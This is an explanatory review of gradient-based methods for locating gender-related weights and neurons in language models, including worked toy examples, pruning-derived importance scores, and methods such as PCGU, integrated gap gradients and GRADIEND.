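# Locating gender-related weights in language models with gradients, and how consistent the results are

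## What it means to locate gender in a model's weights

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every word that could fill a gap in a text. It computes these probabilities from its weights (or parameters), which are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. GPT-2 small, an English model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124 million weights, and larger models have billions. None of them is labeled with what it does. Locating gender in a model's weights means identifying the ones most involved in determining the relative probabilities of words such as "she" and "he".

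*GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025) introduces a method of the same name, in which a simple second network learns a feature such as gender from a language model's gradients. The paper illustrates the choice between pronouns with a sentence that has one word hidden: "Alice explained the vision as best [MASK] could". "She" fits the name Alice, so Drechsel and Herbold call it the factual target and call "he", which they put in its place, the counterfactual target. A well-trained model gives "she" a much higher probability than "he". Locating gender then becomes the fairly concrete problem of finding which weights would have to change for the model to write "he" instead.

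### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks each one up in an embedding matrix that holds a vector (a row of numbers) for every token in the vocabulary. The vector for "Alice" then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to it. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the update as

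$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what the attention part of the layer contributes, and $f_i^l$ is what the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward) part contributes.

Attention moves information from one position in the text to another. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the basic function of a head as retrieving relevant information. A head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how strongly one position draws on each of the others, and the value and output matrices determine what information the head copies between them. In the Alice sentence, one or more heads have to move information from "Alice" to the gap, because the gap itself doesn't indicate who did the explaining.

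The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The values between the two matrices are the neurons. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at the gap into a score for each word in the vocabulary, and the model converts the scores into probabilities.

A single weight is one entry in one of these matrices.

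### Predicting a word and correcting the prediction

Transformers learn by predicting words, in one of two ways. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines masked language modelling as predicting a word in the middle of a text from the words on both sides. BERT, a 2018 model from Google, works this way, so when it fills the gap in "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could", it can use "could" as well as the words before the gap. A left-to-right model such as GPT-2 or Llama predicts each word only from the words before it, in this case "Alice explained the vision as best".

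Little is lost in this example because the name comes first. But German articles precede the nouns that determine their form, so a left-to-right model has to predict *der*, *die* or *das* before it reaches the noun. Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) addressed this in *Understanding or Memorizing?* by giving such models an extra classifier that uses the words on both sides of the article.

The loss measures how bad a guess was. For a single target word it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that word:

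$$L = -\log p(\text{target})$$

Suppose a model gives "she" a probability of 0.9 and "he" a probability of 0.05. For the same sentence and the same weights, the loss is about 0.1 if the target is "she" and about 3 if it is "he".

The gradient of the loss has one entry for every weight in the model. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly while all the others stayed fixed. A positive entry means that lowering the weight would make the target more likely, a negative entry means that raising it would, and an entry near zero means that small changes to the weight make almost no difference. During training, the optimiser uses the gradient for each batch of text to move every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. Researchers who want to locate gender compute the same gradient but examine it before changing any weights. For the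 Alice sentence, they can compute it once with "she" as the target and once with "he", then compare the two lists.

The comparison relies on the minimal pair, a tool from linguistics in which two items differ in only one respect. For example, anyone who prefers "the keys are" to "the keys is" must be responding to the verb. Here the sentence stays the same and the rival targets are "she" and "he". The two gradients share whatever doesn't depend on which pronoun is the target, such as the need for a pronoun at that spot, so their difference should reflect the choice between the two words. Other studies change the input instead. *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias* (Chintam, Beloch and colleagues, 2023) compares the model's next word after sentences like "The nurse said that" and "The man said that". With either method, the inference is weaker if the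 pair differs in more than gender, as "nurse" and "man" do.

### Three things called gender

When a model writes "she" after "Alice", it follows the gender that the name conventionally indicates. Nouns such as "mother" and "son" also indicate gender, even when they refer to no particular person. In *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, Cao and Daumé (2019) give the example "Every son loves his parents", where "his" follows from the meaning of "son". They call this lexical gender and distinguish it from referential gender, which requires a real referent. Research on language models tends to merge the two. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) use "factual gender" for cases like woman/she and also for names, though they acknowledge that assuming someone's gender from a name can be wrong.

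A stereotyped association links a word to a gender that its meaning doesn't specify. For example, a model trained on a lot of human writing will lean towards "she" for "nurse" and "he" for "mechanic". People do this too. Cao and Daumé note that many speakers who hear "My cousin is a librarian" will infer that the cousin is female. Work on bias usually focuses on these stereotyped associations. *Dual Debiasing* (2025) argues for removing them while preserving factual gender, which a model needs to get ordinary facts and translations right.

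Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes that other words must agree with. In German, the word for spoon is masculine (*der Löffel*), the word for fork is feminine (*die Gabel*) and the word for knife is neuter (*das Messer*), and nothing about the objects explains the difference. The article also changes with the noun's role in the sentence, so *der* can appear before a feminine noun. Modern English is usually considered to have no such system.

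A method that locates one of these can easily miss another, because a gradient reflects only the sentences and targets used to compute it. Drechsel and Herbold built their gender data from sentences containing exactly one first name from a list of 1,398 names that have a single gender and no second meaning. They excluded sentences with gendered nouns or with words like "his" and "her", so that only the name could determine the pronoun. The drawback of this careful design is that a weight that helps tie "nurse" to "she" but plays no part in tying "Alice" to "she" will get a score near zero, even if it contributes heavily to stereotyped output.

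How often this happens depends on how separate the senses are within the model, and in English they seem not to be very separate. Veloso and Schütze searched two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B, for circuits, which are small networks of connected components that reproduce most of the model's behaviour on a task. In Llama, a circuit found with stereotyped prompts ("The nurse identifies as…") fully recovered the model's performance on prompts where a pronoun revealed the gender. Circuits found with names carried over least well to other tasks. Weights found with the Alice sentence might also carry over poorly, since names are its only source of gender, but a circuit is much coarser than a list of weights and the two may not behave alike.

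In languages with grammatical gender, it is easier to mistake grammar for bias. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, point out that most methods for reducing bias come from work on English and treat any gender signal as unwanted. Applied to Spanish or French, such a method would also target ordinary agreement between nouns and articles. Grammatical gender can't simply be set aside either, because it can carry social associations even in nouns that don't refer to people. Spanish writers, for example, often give the moon (*luna*, feminine) qualities like softness and the sun (*sol*, masculine) qualities like strength.

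Almost all of this research treats gender as binary. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems. Of the 151 that dealt with gender, 138 considered only binary gender, and 114 of those named this as a limitation. The usual explanation was that the available datasets have only two labels. An earlier survey of 304 papers, *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), also found that research treated gender as binary, and that it focused heavily on English.

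In gradient methods, the restriction to two genders is built into the measurement as well as the labels, because the measurement compares two words. Singular "they" fits the Alice sentence but has no place on a scale from "she" to "he". Cao and Daumé also warn against inferring a person's gender from a pronoun, since the genders a language marks often don't match the genders people live by. It is safest to say only that the Alice sentence can locate weights involved in choosing between two English pronouns after a first name.

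### Activations, components and single weights

Much of what researchers know about gender inside language models concerns activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a text. These change with every sentence, while the weights stay fixed. The standard tool for studying activations is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as the gender of the person described, from the activations at one layer. If the probe succeeds easily, those activations must contain information about the property.

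Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, probed every layer of BERT, RoBERTa and other masked language models using 396,347 English biographies. Their probing method scores how easily the gender label can be extracted from each layer. The signal faded through the early and middle layers and was strongest in the last one. They also found that reducing bias in a model's output can leave the encoded gender unchanged or strengthen it. Extra training with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, improved BERT-base on all three of their bias benchmarks, but its final-layer gender score rose from 23.47 to 24.63.

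A probe cannot locate gender in a model's weights, for two reasons. First, activations can contain information that does not affect the model's output, as Drechsel and colleagues stress in their work on German. Second, even when the model uses the information, a strong signal at the last layer does not show which weights produced it. The gender cue in "Alice" may start in the embedding matrix and pass through an attention head in a middle layer before a probe at the last layer detects it.

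Other researchers identify which components matter by intervening on them. In an early example from 2023, Chintam and colleagues applied three causal methods to the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. Five heads, mostly in the later layers, ranked in the top ten under all three methods. An earlier study of the same model family had pointed to the middle layers, and Chintam and colleagues suspected that the difference came from the choice of sentences.

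Later studies still differ on which layers carry gender. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) summarizes studies of attention heads and neurons as mostly placing bias in the final layers, though in some models the neurons appear in both the first and last layers. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) reports more gender neurons in the early layers of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whereas competing methods pick out neurons in later layers. Some of these findings may be compatible. In the search models that *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026) examines, the gender signal enters at the embeddings and a few late attention heads gather it, so early and late locations could both be correct for different stages. Those heads also help match search terms to documents, so "gender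 heads" is a misleading name for them.

Individual weights are a much finer target than any of these components. A single attention head in GPT-2 small has 196,608 weights and a single neuron has about 1,500, based on the matrix dimensions listed in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024). Researchers who rank weights often keep the top 1,000, which is fewer than one neuron has, and these may be scattered across every layer. Knowing that a head matters is therefore little help in identifying which of its weights matter, and a list of important weights may not correspond to any recognisable component.

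### What would count as success

Any scoring rule will produce a top 1,000 weights, so a list alone shows nothing. One thing to establish is whether the listed weights matter for gender. This requires changing them and checking whether the model's preference between "she" and "he" shifts and whether the rest of its language remains intact.

The method may also find different weights when the data change. The ranking will shift somewhat if Alice is replaced with Emma, the sentences come from a different corpus, or the scoring network is trained again from another random start. If two lists of top-ranked weights barely overlap, each reflects its own data more than gender.

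A list of weights can meet one of these criteria and fail the other. It could be perfectly stable because certain weights have large gradients on any sentence, with or without a pronoun. Or several quite different lists might each be enough to turn "she" into "he". Even agreement between lists would not show modularity, which means having separable groups of weights that each serve one function and little else.

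## How gradients are turned into importance scores for weights

Researchers rank weights by giving each one an importance score. The gradient contains one number per weight, and the simplest score is the absolute value of that number. Other scores combine the gradient with the weight's own value, with gradients from other sentences, or with gradients computed while part of the model is scaled down. These scores measure different things, so the top-ranked weights for the same sentence can differ from one score to another.

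### A model with three weights

Suppose that "she" and "he" are the only words that can fill a gap, and that a toy model computes the probability of "she" as

$$p = P(\text{she}) = \sigma(w \cdot x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot x}}$$

Here $x = (2, 0.5, 0)$ holds three numbers derived from the rest of the sentence, and $w = (0.1, 1.2, 3)$ holds the model's three weights. The sum $w \cdot x$ is 0.2 + 0.6 + 0 = 0.8, which the function $\sigma$ (the sigmoid) turns into a probability of about 0.69. If "she" is the factual target, the loss is about 0.37 and its gradient is

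$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = -(1 - p)\,x_i$$

The factor $1 - p$, about 0.31, is the probability the model gives to the wrong word. Multiplying it by the inputs gives a gradient of −0.62, −0.155 and 0. The minus signs mean raising either of the first two weights would make "she" more likely. The third weight has no effect on this sentence because its input is zero.

The table compares the main scores, ignoring signs, with the real effect of deleting each weight, which means setting it to zero.

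| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the weight | 0.1 | 1.2 | 3 |
| Gradient magnitude | 0.62 | 0.155 | 0 |
| Squared gradient, target "she" | 0.384 | 0.024 | 0 |
| Fisher information | 0.856 | 0.053 | 0 |
| Gradient times weight | 0.062 | 0.186 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.081 | 0.242 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Real rise in loss after deletion | 0.066 | 0.227 | 0 |

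### Gradient magnitude

Gradient magnitude measures how quickly the loss changes when a weight moves slightly. The first weight ranks highest on this measure because changing it by 0.01 shifts the loss by about 0.006, four times as much as the same change in the second. This is a sensible measure for finding where a small edit would most alter the pronoun.

One problem with using gradient size as the score is that it depends on the scale of the inputs. Suppose an earlier layer produced 0.2 instead of 2 as the first input, and the first weight were 1 instead of 0.1. The model would compute the same probability, but the first weight's gradient would fall from 0.62 to 0.062, and the second weight would now have the larger gradient. Inputs in different parts of a transformer differ in size, so a weight in one layer can have a larger gradient than a weight in another without playing a larger role.

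Gradient magnitude also suffers from saturation, meaning that a model's output flattens once it is confident. At a probability of 0.999, the factor $1 - p$ is 0.001, and every gradient in the toy model is about 300 times smaller than at 0.69. This does not change the order of the weights within that sentence. But an average over many sentences mostly reflects those on which the model is unsure, because the ones it handles best contribute almost nothing.

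### Gradient times weight

A different approach is to ask how much worse the model would do without a given weight. The direct way to find out is to delete each weight in turn and run the model again, which would take 124 million runs for GPT-2 small. Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, avoid this with a Taylor expansion, which estimates a function's value at one point from its slope and curvature at another. Deleting a weight moves it by $-w_i$, so to first order the loss changes by

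$$L(w_i = 0) - L(w) \approx -w_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}$$

They square this product so that harmful and helpful weights both count as important. All the products are available from a single gradient computation.

In the toy model the estimates are 0.062 for the first weight and 0.186 for the second, which reverses the order given by gradient magnitude. The true effects are 0.066 and 0.227, so the ranking is right and the numbers are slightly low. Most of the shortfall comes from curvature. *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* gives the second-order formula for deleting one weight, as *Taxonomy of Saliency Metrics for Channel Pruning* (2019) sets it out:

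$$-w_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} + \frac{w_i^2}{2}\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i^2}$$

The extra term raises the estimate for the second weight to 0.225, but second derivatives take a lot of computation in a large model. Most importance scores come from pruning, the removal of weights to make a network smaller, and *Resource-Efficient Pruning for Transformer via Low-Rank Importance Estimation* (2026) reports that many pruning methods still use first-order gradients.

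Multiplying the gradient by the weight solves the problem of scale. If the first input shrinks tenfold and the first weight grows tenfold, the product stays at 0.062. The product is also better than ranking weights by size alone, which would put the third weight first even though it has no effect here. In image-recognition networks, Molchanov and colleagues found a rank correlation above 93% between their estimates and a reliable measure of true importance. They scored filters, which are groups of many weights, so the figure doesn't directly apply to single weights in a language model.

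Saturation remains a serious problem. Multiplying all three toy weights by ten raises the probability of "she" to 0.9997. Deleting the second weight then raises the loss by 0.127, but gradient times weight predicts a rise of only 0.002. The estimate is too low because the slope is nearly flat at the current weights, and the calculation extends that slope all the way to a weight of zero.

In the same enlarged model, deleting the first weight alone raises the loss by 0.002 and deleting the second alone raises it by 0.127, but deleting both raises it by 0.693. Each weight partly compensates when the other is deleted, so individual scores understate the effect of deleting both. Molchanov and colleagues treat weights as independent when they define importance, but they remove only about 2% of the filters at a time and then score the rest again, because each filter's contribution changes as others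 are removed.

Some evidence also suggests that the score is unstable. *MoreauPruner* (2024) argues that first-order scores in large language models are sensitive to small changes in the weights, so pruning may remove different parts of two nearly identical models.

Gradient magnitude and gradient times weight can both be valid importance scores, because adjusting a weight and deleting it are different operations. Gradient magnitude comes closer to measuring which weights would have to change, while gradient times weight is better suited to finding which weights the model relies on now. For example, a weight of zero always scores zero on gradient times weight, even though raising it might be an efficient way to turn "she" into "he".

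### Squared gradients and Fisher information

Squaring a gradient removes its sign, so squares from different sentences can't cancel when researchers add them up. The average squared gradient is closely related to Fisher information, a quantity from statistics that measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to its parameters. For weight $i$ it is

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x)}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(y \mid x)}{\partial w_i}\right)^2\right]$$

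The outer average is over sentences $x$, and the inner one is over words $y$, weighted by the probability the model gives each word, regardless of which word is correct. *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks* (Sung, Nair and Raffel, 2021) explains how this relates to importance. If the weights change slightly, the distance between the old and new predictions grows with the square of the change, and the Fisher information determines how fast. The full Fisher information is a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too large to compute, so researchers keep only the diagonal, which has one number per weight and omits the interactions between weights.

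In the toy model, the squared gradient is $(1-p)^2 x_i^2$ for "she", which has probability $p$, and $p^2 x_i^2$ for "he", which has probability $1-p$. Their probability-weighted average is $p(1-p)x_i^2$, or 0.856, 0.053 and 0 for the three weights. Many researchers instead use a shortcut called the empirical Fisher, which squares the gradient for only the correct word from the dataset and gives 0.384, 0.024 and 0. Both versions rank the weights in the same order as gradient magnitude here, and they share its dependence on scale and its weakness when the model is confident.

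It is less clear whether the shortcut matters in larger models. Sung and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly for choosing which weights to train. They matched ordinary training on a set of language-understanding tasks by training only the top 0.5% of weights in BERT-large. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) reports almost identical performance from a substitute that needs even less computation, the running total of squared gradients that some optimisers already keep. But *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (2019) argues that the usual justifications for the empirical version fail on simple examples and that it could mislead people who use it to study networks. Good performance after training is weak evidence on this point, since several different sets of weights might be good enough to train.

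The larger difficulty for locating gender is that Fisher information is not specific to gender. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026) shows that, at each gap, a weight's Fisher information equals the variance of its effect on word scores across the likely words. A weight that raises one likely word's score much more than another's therefore has high Fisher information, even if the words are "tea" and "coffee". If "she" and "he" are the only likely words, a weight that raises both equally has little.

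Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound that applies to several kinds of training:

$$|g_i| \le c\,\sqrt{F_i}$$

Here $g_i$ is the average gradient for weight $i$, and $c$ depends on the training signal but is the same for every weight. A weight with low Fisher information therefore can't have a large average gradient unless $c$ is large. They tested this on a model with 1.7 billion weights that they were training to solve mathematics problems. Before training, the 1% of weights with the highest Fisher information included 47.4% of the 1% with the largest gradients, compared with the 1% expected from a random choice. So even if one gradient ranking came from pronouns and another from something unrelated, the two could share many top weights simply because the model's output is sensitive to those weights.

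### Integrated gradients

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) designed integrated gradients to deal with saturation. They illustrate the problem with a function that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the input is responsible for the output being 1 rather than 0.

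Their solution is to choose a baseline, move from it to the actual input in a straight line, and add up the gradients along the way. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) describes the plain gradient as the value at the very end of this path, where the function may already be flat. Sundararajan and colleagues scored the inputs to a network, but the same integral works for weights. With a baseline of zero it is

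$$\text{IG}_i = w_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial L(\alpha w)}{\partial w_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ scales all the weights up from zero to their actual values. The scores have a useful property called completeness, which means that they add up to the total change along the path. The toy model's loss falls from 0.693 with all weights at zero to 0.371 with the real weights. Integrated gradients divide that fall of 0.322 into 0.081 for the first weight and 0.242 for the second, with a small rounding error. In the version with weights ten times larger, they assign 0.17 and 0.52, so the second weight no longer disappears.

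The result depends on the baseline, though, and zero is an awkward one for a whole language model. Starting from zero means computing gradients for models whose weights are all, for example, a tenth of their proper size. Such a model doesn't produce sensible text, and its gradients may have little to do with how the real model chooses pronouns. The way credit is split between interacting inputs is also a matter of convention. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, while another well-known method gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two results somewhat subjective. Integrated gradients also take more computation, since they needed between 20 and 300 calls to the network where a plain gradient takes one.

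### Subtracting one gradient from another

None of these scores is specific to gender, so Drechsel and Herbold use the gradient difference, which is the gradient for the factual target minus the gradient for the counterfactual one.

In the toy model, the factual gradient is $-(1-p)x$. If "he" is the target instead, the loss is $-\log(1-p)$ and the gradient is $p\,x$. Subtracting gives

$$-(1-p)\,x - p\,x = -x$$

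The difference between the factual and counterfactual gradients does not depend on the probability $p$. It is (−2, −0.5, 0) at both $p = 0.69$ and $p = 0.999$, even though the factual gradient shrinks to (−0.002, −0.0005, 0) at the higher value. At that point, almost all of the difference comes from the counterfactual target, to which the model assigns a very low probability.

In a real language model, the loss for a target word is minus that word's score before the conversion to probabilities (its logit), plus a term that depends on all the words in the vocabulary. This second term is the same whichever word is the target, so it cancels when one gradient is subtracted from the other. That leaves the gradient of the score for "he" minus the score for "she", which measures how each weight affects the choice between the two words. A weight that affects both scores equally gets zero.

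In their work on German articles, Drechsel and colleagues found that models were often so confident of the correct article that factual gradients were close to zero, and training on them was unstable. They used the gradient for the alternative article as input instead.

Subtraction doesn't solve the problem of scale, so the first weight in the toy example still ranks highest because its input is large. Multiplying each weight's difference by the weight itself gives 0.2 and 0.6, which is how far $w \cdot x$ would fall if that weight alone were zero. Subtraction also doesn't separate gender from any other difference between the words "she" and "he".

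### Averages over sentences and totals over components

A ranking from one sentence would be of little use, so researchers combine gradients from many sentences, and the result depends on whether they keep the signs. Suppose the toy model receives input $x_A$ for a sentence about Alice and $x_B$ for one about Bob. The gradient difference is $-x_A$ for Alice, whose factual target is "she", and $+x_B$ for Bob, whose factual target is "he". If a weight receives the same input in both sentences, its two differences average to zero. Taking absolute values or squares before averaging would preserve the weight's full score.

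Cancellation can be useful. A weight that gets the same input from "Alice" and "Bob" can't help the model tell them apart, although it can make "she" or "he" more likely for both names. A signed average of factual-minus-counterfactual differences cancels out such a weight. If researchers always subtract "he" from "she" instead, the Bob sentence also contributes $-x_B$ and the weight is not cancelled out. The choice of average therefore determines whether the ranking favours weights that respond to the name or weights that make one pronoun more likely regardless of the name. GRADIEND learns one direction from many gradients instead of using a fixed formula.

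Pruning researchers face the same choice. *An Efficient Sparse Fine-Tuning with Low Quantization Error via Neural Network Pruning* (2025) describes a common score that averages gradient times weight over the data before taking the absolute value. A well-trained model has an average gradient near zero on its training data, so a weight can be vital to many individual examples and still get a low score. Similarly, Molchanov and colleagues found that for large groups of weights, adding up the products and then squaring the total gave a very low correlation with the group's true importance, so they usually square each product before adding.

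How weights are combined also affects which part of a model seems to matter. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) compared 442 paragraphs that GPT-Neo 125M could recite word for word with 12,422 that it couldn't. They divided each of this open model's 12 layers into 50 components, namely the four matrices of each of its 12 attention heads and the two matrices of the MLP. They scored each component by the largest absolute gradient of any weight in it.

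By this measure, the value matrix of one attention head in layer 1 was the most prominent component. Stoehr and colleagues also summed the absolute gradients over all the attention weights and all the MLP weights in each layer. These totals show the same general shift toward relatively larger gradients in the lower layers for memorised paragraphs. But they combine the 12 heads of a layer into one number, so they can't show whether a single head stands out.

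Scoring a component by its maximum gradient favours components with one extreme value, while scoring it by the total favours components with many weights. Suppose one component has a single gradient of 10 and 999 zeros, and another has 1,000 gradients of 0.1. The maximum ranks the first higher (10 against 0.1), and the total ranks the second higher (100 against 10), so either could be reported as the location of a behaviour. Stoehr and colleagues describe memorisation as spread over many components, even though one attention head stands out.

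They also tested the weight-level ranking by trying to make the model forget the paragraphs while leaving its other continuations intact. Training only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients removed more of the memorised text than training all of them, and did less damage to the other continuations. Training a random 0.1% failed. Comparing a selected set with a random set of the same size is a strong test because it separates the effect of which weights are changed from the benefit of changing very few.

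### Partitioned contrastive gradient unlearning

Before GRADIEND, Yu, Jeoung and colleagues (2023) used paired gradients in *Unlearning Bias in Language Models by Partitioning Gradients* to find and retrain the parts of BERT and similar models that link occupations to pronouns. Their data were 240 pairs of sentences from Winogender, a dataset about people identified by occupation. In one pair, a professor misses a talk because "he" or "she" was preparing for the keynote. Nothing in the sentence indicates the professor's gender, so any preference for one pronoun reflects a stereotype.

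The procedure first computes the gradient of the probability of each pronoun. It then divides the model's weight matrices into rows or columns, which Yu and colleagues call weight vectors. BERT-base, with 110 million weights, has about 114,000 vectors if they use rows and 88,000 if they use columns. For each vector they compare the two gradients using cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions:

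$$\text{similarity}_i = \frac{\nabla_1^i \cdot \nabla_2^i}{\lVert \nabla_1^i \rVert\,\lVert \nabla_2^i \rVert}$$

The method treats the vectors with the lowest similarity as the most important for bias. It changes only the $k$ lowest-similarity vectors, in the direction that makes the stereotypical pronoun less likely, and ranks the vectors again for every batch of 64 pairs. Statistics from news text determine which pronoun is stereotypical for each occupation.

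This score can't rank individual weights, because two single numbers have a cosine similarity of either 1 or −1. It also ignores the size of the gradients, so a vector that barely affects the pronoun can rank first. When "he" and "she" take up nearly all the probability, one can gain only if the other loses, so the two gradients point in almost exactly opposite directions for every vector. The ranking then depends on the small share of probability left for other words.

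Yu and colleagues tested the edited models on StereoSet, a benchmark that compares a stereotypical sentence with an anti-stereotypical one and a nonsensical one. Its stereotype score is how often, as a percentage, the model scores the stereotypical sentence higher than the anti-stereotypical one (ideally 50). Its language modelling score is how often it scores a meaningful sentence higher than the nonsensical one (ideally 100). For the version of BERT-base that distinguishes capital letters, the best setting changed 3,000 row vectors, or under 3% of the total. The stereotype score improved from 56.9 to 53.4, and the language modelling score fell from 87.3 to 83.7. Changing all the weights improved the stereotype score further, to 51.3, but the language modelling score fell to 59.6.

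This shows that restricting the edit helps. It is harder to tell whether the ranking found the right weights, because changing 3% of a model usually does less damage than changing all of it. Yu and colleagues say that training randomly chosen weights had much the same effect as training all of them, which would support their ranking, but they give no figures. Selecting weights by row also worked about as well as selecting them by column, although the two methods divide the matrices quite differently.

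Other results were weaker. On a second benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, the edit only moved the bias score from 55.1 to 54.8. ALBERT, a smaller model that already had a perfect stereotype score, got slightly worse. Yu and colleagues also tried using the gradient difference for the update, with the model's current preference used to choose which pronoun to discourage, but this barely changed the models.

### Integrated gap gradients

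*The Devil is in the Neurons* (Liu, Liu et al., 2024) adapted integrated gradients to search for "social bias neurons" in BERT and RoBERTa. The study used 193,800 prompts, built from 17 sentence templates, 600 forms of judgemental adjectives and 19 pairs of social groups. Of these prompts, 10,200 compare "female" with "male". A typical one is "The Gender of this lonely person is [MASK]".

Their score applies to MLP neurons. If $\bar{a}$ is a neuron's normal activation on a prompt, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two group words, the score is

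$$\text{IG}^2 = \bar{a} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial\,\bigl|P(d_1 \mid \alpha \bar{a}) - P(d_2 \mid \alpha \bar{a})\bigr|}{\partial a}\,d\alpha$$

The neuron's activation is raised from zero to its normal value in 20 steps, and the score adds up the effect on the gap between the two probabilities. Liu and colleagues call this gap a difference between logits, but the formula uses probabilities. They keep every neuron whose score is at least a fifth of the highest score.

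For gender, this rule left an average of 1.09 of BERT-base's 36,864 MLP neurons. The rule always keeps the top-scoring neuron, so an average this close to one means that a second neuron rarely had a fifth of the top score. Ethnicity had the highest average, at 14.57.

To check the method, Liu and colleagues changed the selected neurons in FairBERTa, a version of RoBERTa that other researchers had retrained to reduce bias. On gender prompts with negative adjectives, switching the neurons off reduced the gap by 23%, and doubling their activation increased it by 29%. Changing the same number of random neurons had very little effect. The formula nearly guarantees the first result, because it varies one neuron's activation at a time, so the exact integral equals the normal gap minus the gap with that neuron switched off. The doubling test is more informative, because the integral covers only activations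 between zero and the normal value.

StereoSet was a more independent test. With the neurons switched off, the stereotype score of the same BERT-base model fell from 56.9 to 52.8, while its language modelling score fell only from 87.3 to 86.6. Liu and colleagues also tried ordinary integrated gradients, scoring neurons separately for each group word and switching off every neuron selected for either word. The language modelling score then fell to 31.5. This is good evidence for scoring the contrast between two words directly, since many neurons that help predict either word also contribute to other predictions.

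The neurons were fairly consistent across templates but highly specific to the judgement being made. In BERT, different templates for the same pair of ethnic groups and the same type of adjective shared an average of 10.97 of 14.57 neurons. When the groups or the type of adjective changed, an average of only 0.34 neurons were shared. The method thus seems to find neurons for particular combinations of group and judgement rather than a general representation of ethnicity. Liu and colleagues don't give the corresponding figures for gender.

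Most of the neurons were in the last three layers, which may partly reflect how the score is calculated. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) points out that in deep language models, later layers transform and sometimes suppress the effect of a neuron in an early layer, so its individual contribution to the output tends to be small. A neuron near the output affects the probabilities more directly.

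In November 2026, *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* extended the method to three newer models that generate text, using seven kinds of bias and four languages. It dropped the absolute value and subtracted the less stereotypical answer from the more stereotypical one, so a neuron's effects can cancel out if it widens the gap on some prompts and narrows it on others. Switching off the selected neurons reduced bias in question answering by 85% in Llama 3.1, 26% in Olmo 3 and 22% in Gemma 3. But Llama's accuracy on general knowledge tests also fell from 53.5% to 43.2%, compared with drops of 4.4 points for Gemma and 1.5 for Olmo. Among the top 500 neurons for each kind of bias, an average of 35% to 44% of the gender neurons, depending on the model, also appeared in the list for another kind, such as age or religion.

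## GRADIEND: learning one gender direction from many gradients

GRADIEND, short for "gradient encoder-decoder", learns from the gradients of thousands of sentences and produces a single number that represents gender and a matching update to the language model's weights. Drechsel and Herbold presented the method at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The update also gives every weight a score, so it can be used to rank the weights.

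### The network and its training

Let $g$ be the gradient for the factual target of a sentence, with one entry for each of the model's $n$ weights. The encoder compresses it into one number:

$$h = \tanh(W_e \cdot g + b_e)$$

$W_e$ is a list of $n$ learned numbers. The encoder multiplies each entry of the gradient by the corresponding number, adds up the products and a constant $b_e$, and uses the function tanh to squeeze the total into the range from −1 to 1. The result is the encoded value. The decoder then expands it into $n$ numbers again:

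$$\hat{d} = h\,W_d + b_d$$

Both $W_d$ and $b_d$ have $n$ entries, so GRADIEND has $3n + 1$ parameters, about three times as many as the model it analyses. That is roughly 330 million for BERT-base and 9.6 billion for Llama 3.2 3B.

Training adjusts these parameters to minimise the squared error

$$\lVert h\,W_d + b_d - d \rVert^2$$

where $d$ is the gradient difference, factual minus counterfactual. One formula in the paper prints the factual gradient as the decoder's target. This looks like a slip, because the paper's own statement of the problem uses the difference, as does the loss in the later work on German.

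The loss contains no gender label, but the decoder's only input is the single number $h$. The targets for Alice ("she" minus "he") and Bob ("he" minus "she") point in roughly opposite directions, so $h$ is most useful for switching between them. A successful encoder therefore outputs values near +1 for one gender and near −1 for the other. Which gender gets the plus sign is arbitrary, so Drechsel and Herbold flip the signs where necessary to make female positive.

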